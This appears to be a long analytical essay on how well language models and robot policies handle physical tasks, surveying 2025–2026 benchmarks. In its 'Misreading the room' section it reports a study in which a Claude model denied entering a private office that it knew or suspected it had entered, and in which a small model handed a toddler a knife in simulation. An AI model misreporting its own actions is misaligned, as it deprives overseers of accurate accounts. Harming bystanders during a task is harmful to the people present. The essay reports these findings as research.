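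Newer models keep raising the scores. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time on sixteen tasks with a real two-armed robot, each repeated thirty times. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in those tests before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index that combines several robot benchmarks, ranked language models first and second in November, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. The index shows no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, followed by a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds within three months. It also describes the best systems as slow and expensive, and most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

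### Where this leaves the three answers

The results mostly support the view that the parts exist and connect easily. Adding a compass reading or a cursor, or changing the form of command, took almost no effort, and each change made the same robot noticeably more capable. Models can now write some of the connecting software themselves. When Astra studied the demonstrations, it wrote programs to calculate joint angles and find suitable example movements. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark that also tests this ability. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only its own notes and code for ten new scenes.

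However, a model can perform badly even through a connection that works perfectly. An update might simply expose a machine's motors to the model, which is the interface through which models perform worst. Models could write programs that balanced the robot dog, but in the dog's navigation tests, and when Astra directed the real humanoid, an existing controller handled the walking. Isola's hope that one model could operate any machine is therefore more plausible for machines that come with good low-level controllers, and for jobs in which a pause of several seconds does no harm.

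The pattern of Astra's successes is hard to reconcile with the ad-hoc view. If language models were bad at fitting their actions to particulars, Astra should have done worst on open-ended tasks, where the instruction or the picture determines what to do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 31% of those tasks, while none of the nine trained policies ranked just below it exceeded 4.3%. Astra was worst at precise, well-practised movements. It never completed a tile game that one trained policy won 90% of the time, although it could pick out the right tile.

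Zhang and colleagues also interfered with the robot, without explaining the changes to Astra, in eight scenes it had already solved. Astra still succeeded in six when they mirrored the camera pictures, in four when they reversed the directions of movement, and in three when they shifted every movement at random by about ten centimetres. In one of the successes, it wrote that it had been judging forward and back the wrong way round. The test was small, with one attempt per scene, and some of the successes may have come from persistence alone. But it is an example of a model working out during a task that something was wrong and correcting for it.

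Astra's mistake about having hung up the mug, the invisible walls and the office loops support the ad-hoc view. The sensors usually supplied enough information to reveal the problem, and the model misread it or didn't use it. But the compass and the cursor improved the models' choices without improving their judgement, so at least some of what looks like poor judgement is poor measurement of distances and angles.

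These experiments support the hardware view least, because changing only the model raised the success rate on the same simulated arms from 0.9% to 22.5%. Hardware does matter in some cases, such as the flower and the vase, where adding a second camera in the right place was enough. Precise insertion is weaker evidence for the need for touch than it first appears, because in RoboDojo the best trained policy inserted tubes 59% of the time on the same robots where Astra never succeeded. Astra failed there mostly because it lacked a practised skill, which a new sensor alone would not have supplied.

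## Can models act on partial information in unfamiliar places?

An agent that can't insert a plug may still know where the plug should go. The ad-hoc argument is about knowing what to do, so a fair test of it has to make the movements easy. Researchers ran three such tests on language models in 2025 and 2026. One uses a robot that only has to roll across an office, another uses simple computer games, and in the third the model writes a program that flies a drone.

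### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) tested six language models by having them steer a wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems.

The robot came with a camera, a lidar and software that maps a building, plans paths and avoids obstacles. The model used one tool at a time. It could drive a set distance, turn by an angle, take a photo, view the map, go to a point on the map, exchange messages with people, wait, or return to the charger. While the robot moved, the harness took a picture every second and passed the pictures to the model. Each model tried each task five times.

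| Task | Average of the six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient isn't at their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
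| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the models, 40%, while people averaged 95%. The order of the leading models means little because there were so few attempts (Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11), but the gap between models and people is too wide to be chance. The three people operated the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. This is close to the human-operator test described earlier, and their high scores mean the robot's sensors and motors were good enough for the job.

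Many of the failures were spatial. When the robot could move only four metres at a time, models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, including points behind walls. The researchers attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on this task to luck, because its failed attempts made the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was within range. In another trial, Claude identified the right bag and tried to get a closer look. It turned the robot right by 45 degrees, overshot, and then turned it left by 90 degrees twice. This left the robot facing 135 degrees to the left of where it started. Claude wrote that it was lost, then gave up. The compass reading that helped models steer a robot dog would probably have helped here too.

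The empty-desk test is better evidence for the ad-hoc view. The map marked where the recipient sat, but the recipient had moved. To pass, the model only had to ask where the person was or keep looking. All six models failed every time. If their true success rate were 10%, thirty failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. An agent that updated its beliefs properly would treat the mark on the map as a good guess and become less confident in it after finding the desk empty.

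The waiting task is weaker evidence, because nobody told the models to wait. They were asked to deliver the butter and return to charge, and their standing instructions discouraged unnecessary questions. One of the three people also seems to have failed the task. Still, Grok 4 announced a delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, which is hardly enough time for anyone to reach the tray.

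All these models are more than a year old, so the Butter-Bench scores are best read as a record of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's newer model as better at filling routine gaps from context and at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. That is a developer's description of office work on a computer, so it's only a hint about how Astra would respond to an empty desk.

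### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player sees the screen and can act, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to try things, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games assume only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

In these games, the player can see most of what is there but doesn't know how it behaves, whereas the kitchen robot knew what a cupboard was but not which one held the mug. The player has to discover T, the rule in the belief formula for how actions change the world, and work out which possibilities belong on the list.

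The score depends on how many actions the player needs, which measures how much experience it needs before it understands the game. A program that tries everything until something works therefore scores badly. To set a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Leaving out those who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat.

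In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

Astra's notes show that it did this by turning each game into a compact set of symbols for where things were, what each control did, and which steps came next. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position and direction, and that the player isn't carrying anything. Other notes list mechanisms to extend or retract, in order.

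In a separate run, Astra could also write and execute code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way through, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. It also came up, on its own, with a program to compare its predictions with what happened, which is the sort of error-checking Herd had in mind. The people who set the baseline had no scratch pad or code, so this run isn't a fair comparison with them.

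### Why the harness mattered so much

Astra's score depended heavily on what it could remember. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write. The other harness also keeps its private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. These are the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept between turns |
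|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning mostly helped when Astra had only its notes, but made almost no difference when its earlier reasoning was kept. This is probably because, with only its notes, Astra spent much of its effort working out things it had already worked out. If it concluded that a lever did nothing useful but didn't write that down, it would have to consider the lever again on a later turn. ARC Prize found that in games both harnesses solved, the one that kept the reasoning used 49% fewer tokens and was almost four times as fast, which fits this explanation.

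With no reasoning, the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, although a model that isn't reasoning at length should have little private reasoning to lose. Keeping the earlier conversation therefore probably matters too, but the two changes were made together, so the results don't separate their effects.

The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra with two changed settings, but doesn't mention changing them for the other models, so Astra's 62.7% is probably the fairer comparison. That is still well above the other two scores, but part of the gap in the table comes from memory that the other models may not have had.

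Someone who thinks a newcomer should be able to learn from a notebook would prefer the lower score. The higher score is more relevant to what an agent could do in a kitchen, because a harness there wouldn't have to discard the model's reasoning.

### What the games leave out

Astra's result shows that a language model can build a model of an unfamiliar world by acting in it. It doesn't show whether a roughly complete model of the real world is possible, which JoeTheUser doubts, because the games are small enough for Astra to build a roughly complete model of them. ARC Prize stresses that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and lack the complexity of the real world.

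Determinism makes learning much faster. If a button always does the same thing in the same situation, pressing it once is enough to find out what it does. Suppose instead that a robot pushing a box has to determine whether the box slides properly or tends to stick. A push works 80% of the time if the box slides properly and 50% of the time if it tends to stick. Each success multiplies the odds of sliding by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the box does slide properly, the robot will need about 16 pushes, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1. A person might find out sooner by noticing that the floor is sticky, a kind of detail that a closed game doesn't have.

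The games are also turn-based, so they can't show how well a model reacts to sudden changes. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra doesn't react well enough to such changes around a robot.

Minecraft is less structured, with a large world and no single way to play. In a 141-hour test, Astra got further than any other AI system but spent several hours just farming potatoes after a monster blew it up, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. One anecdote isn't much evidence, but it suggests that choosing what to do next is harder when the game doesn't continually guide the player toward a goal.

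### Finding a person with a drone

Offices are neither deterministic nor closed. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, from July 2026, the goal is to have a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five subtasks and built a simulated version of each, called Drone-Bench:

- **Reconstruct:** turn videos of the office into a three-dimensional model, from which software can produce a flat map of the obstacles.
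- **Localize:** work out where the drone is on that map from its current camera view.
- **Navigate:** plan a path between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls.
- **Detect:** find the target person in the video, given a photograph of their face.
- **Follow:** keep the person in view and at a steady distance as they move.

The model writes programs for these subtasks rather than steering the drone directly. In the discussion under *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, a reader objected that this was too rigid. A person looking for someone would start walking and build a mental map on the way, as Suchman's navigator from Truk might. Andon Labs replied that it had tried letting models choose each movement, but the drone was then too slow to follow anyone, and the models were "really bad at this".

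Drone-Bench tests whether a model can foresee what a drone will encounter and prepare for it. The model can test and revise its program. Once the drone is in the air, the program has to handle noise and a target who walks out of view without the model improvising, so the benchmark is a better test of engineering judgment than of improvisation.

Andon Labs' own staff set the baseline, writing their programs with the help of coding agents. They were AI experts but not full-time roboticists. Andon Labs then tested 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models got further on every subtask. By July the best results were near or above the baseline on four of the five subtasks, but only about 47% of it on reconstruction.

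These are the best of ten runs, which is a generous measure because a model that reaches the baseline in one run out of five has an 89% chance of reaching it at least once in ten. On its average run, Fable 5 reached the baseline on three of the five subtasks. Average performance trailed best performance by about six months.

Fable 5 needed to know how far the drone's camera tilted. Without being told to use the floor, it traced the grout lines between the tiles to the point where they would meet, and got the angle right to within four degrees. It also built its own rough simulation of the following task so that it could catch mistakes before using up an official attempt.

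On the real drone, Fable 5's program followed a person more closely than the baseline program did, but it couldn't fly from one room to another. Errors in its reconstruction caused errors in localization and navigation, and the drone flew into a wall where the model had placed a doorway.

Anthropic and Andon Labs called reconstruction the missing piece and expected that once a model could do it, success at the whole job would soon follow. A model could do it within about two months. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra outperformed the AI-assisted human baseline on all five subtasks. The tests still used one floor plan, a few people and slow flight, so a crowded street or even a second office could cause new problems. But on Drone-Bench, general models are closing a gap in physical judgment from one release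 to the next, which is evidence against the ad-hoc view.

### Misreading the room

A drone can act sensibly on its map and still fly into a wall if the map wrongly shows a doorway there. *Blueprint-Bench 2*, another benchmark from Andon Labs, tests mapping by itself. It gives a model about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and asks for a floor plan. The score depends mainly on whether the plan connects the right rooms. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

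Models found the test hard even though it involves no robot, no time limit and nothing to break. Nearly all could count the rooms, but many couldn't tell which rooms adjoined. GPT-5.5, which now scores 0.362, was the leading model when Andon Labs released the test in May 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 0.586, the same as people, although people did only 12 of the 50 apartments. Fable 5, whose drone hit the wall, scored 0.386, and GPT-6 Astra, which passed the reconstruction subtask, scored 0.497. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but their results fit the idea that spatial perception held the drone back.

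Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which the company adapted for reasoning about the physical world, did no better than random. An earlier version also scored lower than the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro in Butter-Bench. So far, general progress seems to have helped more than specialised training on these tasks.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating perception from judgment. The researchers gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, each once as a written description and once as a simulated robot to control. With the written descriptions, the models nearly always behaved well. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the rate in an ordinary home would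 be different.

If a model would never hand a toddler a knife in a written scenario but does so when controlling a robot, it has the relevant principle. It may not have seen the toddler, or it may have seen the toddler and not connected that with the knife. The written scenario can't show which happened, because whoever wrote it had already picked out the toddler as worth mentioning. JoeTheUser doubts that models can pick out the detail that matters themselves.

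Some of the failures weren't about perception, so a better camera or map wouldn't fix them. For example, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations even though it knew or suspected that it had gone in.

### Telling the causes apart

On this evidence, most of the failures in real and simulated buildings look like poor spatial perception. Models lost their heading, planned routes through walls or put doorways in the wrong place. The robot dog's failed loops around an office corridor were similar. In the games, nearly all of the failures came from lost memory. The empty desk and the invisible walls that the robot dog kept meeting look most like poor inference, but even these cases are uncertain. The models may have looked at the empty chair without noticing that it was empty.

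A fairly simple experiment could separate the three. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the model reads the scene correctly, remembers what it has already seen and done, and draws the right conclusion. Call the probabilities of these p, m and i. If they are independent, the success rate is

S = p × m × i

Now run the same tasks again with an aid that makes perception nearly perfect, such as an accurate written list of everything in view and where it is. The success rate becomes Sₚ = m × i. Then take away that aid and give the model a complete record of its earlier observations and reasoning, which gives Sₘ = p × i. The three unknowns follow:

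p = S / Sₚ,  m = S / Sₘ,  i = Sₚ × Sₘ / S

If the robot succeeds 30% of the time without help, 50% with the list and 40% with the record, then p is 0.6, m is 0.75 and i is about 0.67. A fourth run with both aids should succeed about 67% of the time. If the actual rate is far from that, the causes aren't independent. For example, a model that remembers its earlier views may also interpret the current one better.

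The list would have to include the irrelevant objects too, or whoever wrote it would be working out for the model which objects matter. The experiment would also need many more than five attempts per task. Even with a hundred attempts in each condition, a success rate of 30% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Adding the human-operator test would show how much success is possible.

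The ARC-AGI-3 results supply two of these numbers for the games. If the scores can stand in for success rates, m at maximum effort was about 62.7 / 98.6, or 0.64, and perception and inference together were almost perfect. For the red cursor that gave a model distances to objects on a kitchen counter, the same calculation gives a p of at most 6 / 32, or about 0.19, so without the cursor the model misjudged positions in most of its attempts. Even with the cursor it failed about two times in three, and some of those failures came from clumsy movements, so a robot like the one in Butter-Bench would be better for measuring i. The simplest test would be to show the model its own photograph of the empty desk and ask who is sitting there. If it correctly answers that nobody is, but still leaves the butter, the failure isn't in its perception.

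## Do learned motor skills carry over to new objects and places?

An agent that has correctly worked out that the mug is behind a bowl in the left cupboard still needs a motor policy that can move that bowl and grasp that mug, and the policy probably wasn't trained on either. So Seth Herd's premise that motor networks are well advanced depends on transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. JoeTheUser doubted that anyone could gather enough data for that.

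### Building a vision-language-action model

A VLA usually starts out as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from the web what things look like and what people call them. Its developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, mostly with a person teleoperating. Each moment of a recording supplies the recent observations o (camera images and joint angles), a context C (usually the written instruction) and the movements a that came next. Training adjusts the network, written π, to maximise the average over all the recordings of

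log π(a | o, C)

The network is trained to give a high probability to whatever the robot did, given the same observations and instruction. If the robot fumbled, the network learns to fumble too, so developers have often kept only the good demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence released a VLA called π0.7 in April 2026. It joins a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to a smaller network, the action expert, which produces the movements (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into 50 commands, which cover one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a newer set.

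Because the network starts from random numbers, it can produce one of several good movements rather than their average. If half the demonstrators reached around a bowl to the left and half to the right, the average movement would go straight into the bowl.

Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a single task. Benjie Holson, who devised the household challenges for humanoids, told Scientific American that somebody first teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times. Developers may then apply reinforcement learning to the robot's own attempts. Physical Intelligence had already used this method to make specialist models for espresso, cardboard boxes and laundry.

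### Starting with movement

Pictures and text from the web contain little about how hard to pull a zip or when a box flap will spring back. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* argues for large-scale training on physical interaction itself, whereas most developers had built on vision-language models. The start-up took the same approach with GEN-1, released in April 2026, which it trained from scratch on more than half a million hours of data from people doing manual tasks with wearable devices.

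None of that data came from robots. For each new task GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data, from which it had to learn the task and the robot's body at the same time. Generalist published success rates for three tasks:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
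| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns are the best evidence that pretraining helps, because GEN-1 also had newer reinforcement learning and a different way of running the model. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models, and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. Generalist acknowledges that it did not reach 99% on some of the tasks it tried. Repeating a practised job is also different from doing it somewhere new.

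*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) summarises a larger comparison by the Toyota Research Institute. The institute fine-tuned a pretrained model and compared it with models each trained on a single task, across 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. So experience of other tasks often helps and rarely hurts, which is the minimum we would expect if motor skills carry over at all.

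### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain wrote their assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI. They sorted fourteen tasks into five levels of readiness.

| Level | Tasks | How far robots had got with one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | A robot positioned planks for a shelf while a person drove in the screws |
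| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | A humanoid watered plants but spilled water on the leaves and floor |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | A robot folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, and harder items such as jeans with 75% |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food | Wheeled robots delivered restaurant meals in small parts of a few cities |
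| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items, navigating underwater | Warehouse robots succeeded more than 99% of the time |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, who thought it might be as high as 99.9%. Warehouse robots handle thousands of kinds of objects, so some motor skills clearly carry over to new objects. But a warehouse can be arranged to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, picks items in an area without people and calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

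Physical Intelligence's robots used a key in Holson's challenges, but nobody showed them doing it with an unfamiliar lock. The robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks. A household robot is much less useful if it can open only one lock, but a factory can still profit from such a narrow skill. The battery maker CATL, for example, claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs.

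Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer is the main bottleneck. They think speed matters less, because a slow robot can work while its owner is out, but few people would want to retrain a robot for every new pan. They advise assuming no transfer unless a test explicitly shows it. Navigation is ahead partly because it tolerates small errors, since a robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room but can't grasp a glass.

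Some of these ratings soon needed revising. Rivière and Denain had found no robot that could take a trash bag out of an indoor bin. Two months later, π0.7 could remove the bag and fit a new one, though the test did not include tying up the old bag or carrying it outside.

### Longer prompts in π0.7

Ai and colleagues wanted to train on much more than good demonstrations. Their data includes clumsy demonstrations, failures, earlier models' attempts and video of people. A network that simply copied all of this would learn a blend of good and bad behaviour, so the researchers added descriptions to the prompt:

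- the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door", as well as the overall task
- pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image-generating model supplies when the robot is working
- labels for how long the recording lasted, how good it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake
- whether the commands are joint angles or gripper positions

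The model learns which behaviour goes with which description. When the robot is working, the researchers ask for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. The pictures supply details that words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the fridge handle. During training, the researchers drop parts of the prompt at random so the model can also work without them.

They tested the labels by training models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and then on all of them. The model kept improving as worse recordings were added if it had the labels, but the extra recordings could make it worse if it didn't.

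On familiar tasks such as making espresso, π0.7 roughly matched the specialist models without any fine-tuning. It also followed instructions much better than its predecessors in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The researchers also told it to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of what its training recordings showed. It could do this, so it was not just repeating what robots usually did in such scenes.

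The hardest test of transfer used a different robot. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding laundry with small, light arms, and then had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier and never fold anything in the training data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. With so few attempts, the operators' true rate could easily be several points higher or lower, and people would probably improve with practice. π0.7 also adapted its movements to the new arms. People had tilted the small arms' gripper to pick up the cloth, but π0.7 reached down vertically with the large arms, which suited them better.

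π0.7 handled new tasks best when they were short. It could press the plunger of a French press or wipe a pair of headphones, although nobody had deliberately collected data for either task. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained a planner on the person's instructions, and the planner guided π0.7 about as well as the person had.

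The wording of the instructions greatly affected success. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can…* quotes a researcher as saying that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after about half an hour spent improving the explanation. The robot already had the motor skills, but a test with the first wording would not have revealed them. A language-model agent might learn to give such instructions, though Anthropic found that even the best language models still lower a VLA's success somewhat when they supervise it on familiar tasks.

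Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and fall to between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. They admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because the dataset is so large that it may contain something similar under another name. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining old skills. That is reasonable if all that matters is completing a task, such as cooking a sweet potato, but it is less reassuring about situations that resemble nothing in the data.

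### Folding laundry in unfamiliar homes

*ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the start-up Sunday, reports that the company's wheeled home robot, Memo, folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes that had supplied no training data. The nine types of garment ranged from shorts to blouses, but excluded socks, bras and underwear. Some garments started in piles on a bed, others in a basket on the floor.

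Sunday also measured how the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions changed with the amount of pretraining. Every version received the same further training in the company's own rooms.

| Share of the pretraining data | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

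The first version would have looked nearly finished in a video filmed in Sunday's own rooms, but it failed six times out of seven elsewhere, which is a good reason to follow Rivière and Denain's advice about demonstrations. Each rate in the table comes from only 50 attempts, so the 100% in the last row doesn't rule out a failure rate of a few per cent. The 785 attempts are better evidence of the failure rate.

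Sunday ran and graded the test itself, but it set the rules in advance and published every video. The result covers only one skill, and Memo performs it slowly. The average fold took 2 minutes 19 seconds, so a basket of 20 garments would take about 46 minutes. At a 99.1% success rate per garment, Memo would fold the whole basket without a failure about five times in six.

Sunday attributes the final gains in reliability to training on failures that appear only when the robot works for a long time. In *Import AI 466*, Clark quotes the company as saying that the model can "learn efficiently from recoveries". A recovery is the part of an attempt in which the robot, or a person who takes over, corrects a mistake so that the task can continue. Clean demonstrations contain no recoveries, just as the recordings never show anyone finding an empty cupboard, so a policy trained only on clean demonstrations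 has no example to copy when a sleeve slips.

Sunday has left the details of its method for a later post, but a hypothetical example shows why recovering from mistakes matters. Suppose a fold takes eight steps and each goes wrong 5% of the time. The robot will finish 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of its folds. If it learns to recover from four mistakes out of five, only 1% of steps go wrong for good, and it will finish 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Herd expected this kind of error-checking, but here the motor policy does it without a language model, and fast enough to catch a slipping sleeve.

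### Whole chores and new tasks

In September 2026 Figure tested its humanoid on longer jobs in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), its new model, Helix 2.5, succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. A version without pretraining succeeded in 9%.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure's robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in the living room to pass, and that an attempt failed if a person intervened even once for safety. A robot that put away each toy with 96% reliability would clear a room of 14 toys only about 56% of the time. Comparing the two percentages directly therefore overstates how far Figure's result is behind Memo's.

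Both versions started from random weights, so the rise from 9% to 56% shows that pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour works much better than no pretraining. It can't show whether this works better than starting from a vision-language model, as the previous Helix did.

Other roboticists dispute that the model generalises at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Some of the disagreement may be about what "generalises" means. The homes, toys and towels were new to Helix 2.5, but Figure had trained it on the same three chores in other places, so the test covered new surroundings but not new tasks. The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in the company's video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). When it failed to grasp the last item in a living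 room, it tried again from another angle. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between these results and dependable housework.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that attempts a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of data per task and a very brief round of training, it reached 83%.

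GEN-1.5 also improvised. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana when that was the only tool. Given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, a behaviour the company could not find in the training data. If a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot sometimes moved the paper first. These are small ad-hoc actions of the kind JoeTheUser thought neural networks would struggle with. However, the company chose the examples and does not say how often they occurred. Improvisation can also be unwanted. Robots that had learned only to put one block in one bowl sometimes began sorting blocks by colour.

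Even the companies that make these models still expect to do some training on the robots that will use them. When Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, it invited them to upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the models. But *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), from a newer company called Dream Labs, advertises a model that can control robots it wasn't trained on and do new tasks without demonstrations, from $3 an hour. Outside developers can now test that claim.

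### The data gap

Language models learn from trillions of words that people had already put online. Robots have no comparable store of data on how people handle objects, as *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* points out. Words and movements have no common unit, but reading time gives a rough idea of the gap. At 250 words a minute, ten trillion words would take

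10¹³ / (250 × 60) ≈ 670 million hours

to read. GEN-1's half a million hours is about 1,300 times less, and even that would be hard to collect by teleoperation. One operator working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years. Matching the reading time would take about a third of a million operators a full year.

Dream Labs describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which people won't buy robots until the robots are useful, but making them useful requires data from robots in use. Cars avoided this problem because people had reason to use them before they became self-driving.

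Wearable devices record a person working, without a robot. Generalist's "data hands" are pincers that capture small movements and pictures. The wearer can feel the object, so the movements are quicker and smoother than in teleoperation. Sunday took a similar approach, and its *ACT-1* (2025) reports that the company's earlier model learned without any teleoperated recordings.

Video of people is even cheaper to collect. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to build a huge training set, and reported that robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure now gathers about 35 minutes of human experience every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. At that rate, Figure would match GEN-1's half a million hours in ten days but need 36 years to reach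 670 million hours. Rodney Brooks's objection that video doesn't record forces applies however many hours are collected.

Simulation can produce practice quickly. Figure trained the balance controller of Helix 02 in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Even if each ran no faster than real time, an hour would yield about 23 years of practice. Simulation works well for walking and balance, where simulators are fairly accurate, but the contact forces involved with fingers and cloth are complicated and harder to simulate.

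Hours of training data are a poor measure of what a robot can learn. When Sunday trained a robot on a carefully chosen eighth of its data, the robot succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 64% when trained on an evenly sampled half. π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data than when they removed a random fifth. A robot may therefore learn more from a few thousand hours in many different homes than from a million hours at one workbench.

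The amount of robot data needed for each task is also falling. If GEN-1's figure of one hour held for 10,000 household jobs, the total would be 10,000 hours, or five years' work for one operator, which is affordable. But this estimate is based on the number of jobs, and there are far more situations in which a job can go wrong. Another thousand hours of ordinary kitchen work might not include one cupboard door hanging from a single hinge. JoeTheUser's worry about data therefore looks too pessimistic for common movements but partly justified for rare events.

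### Which motor skills are well along

Companies choose which chores to report, so their results probably overstate what robots in general can do. Robots still fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). In Chen and colleagues' tests on real robots, even the best motor policy failed most of the time. However, performance varies widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show.

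| Kind of task | Best evidence | Does the skill carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around | Commercial delivery and inspection robots | Yes, mostly within areas that the operator has chosen |
| Picking up and moving separate items | Above 99% in warehouses | Yes to new objects, in places arranged for the robot |
| Folding ordinary clothes | Memo, 99.1% | Yes to new homes and garments |
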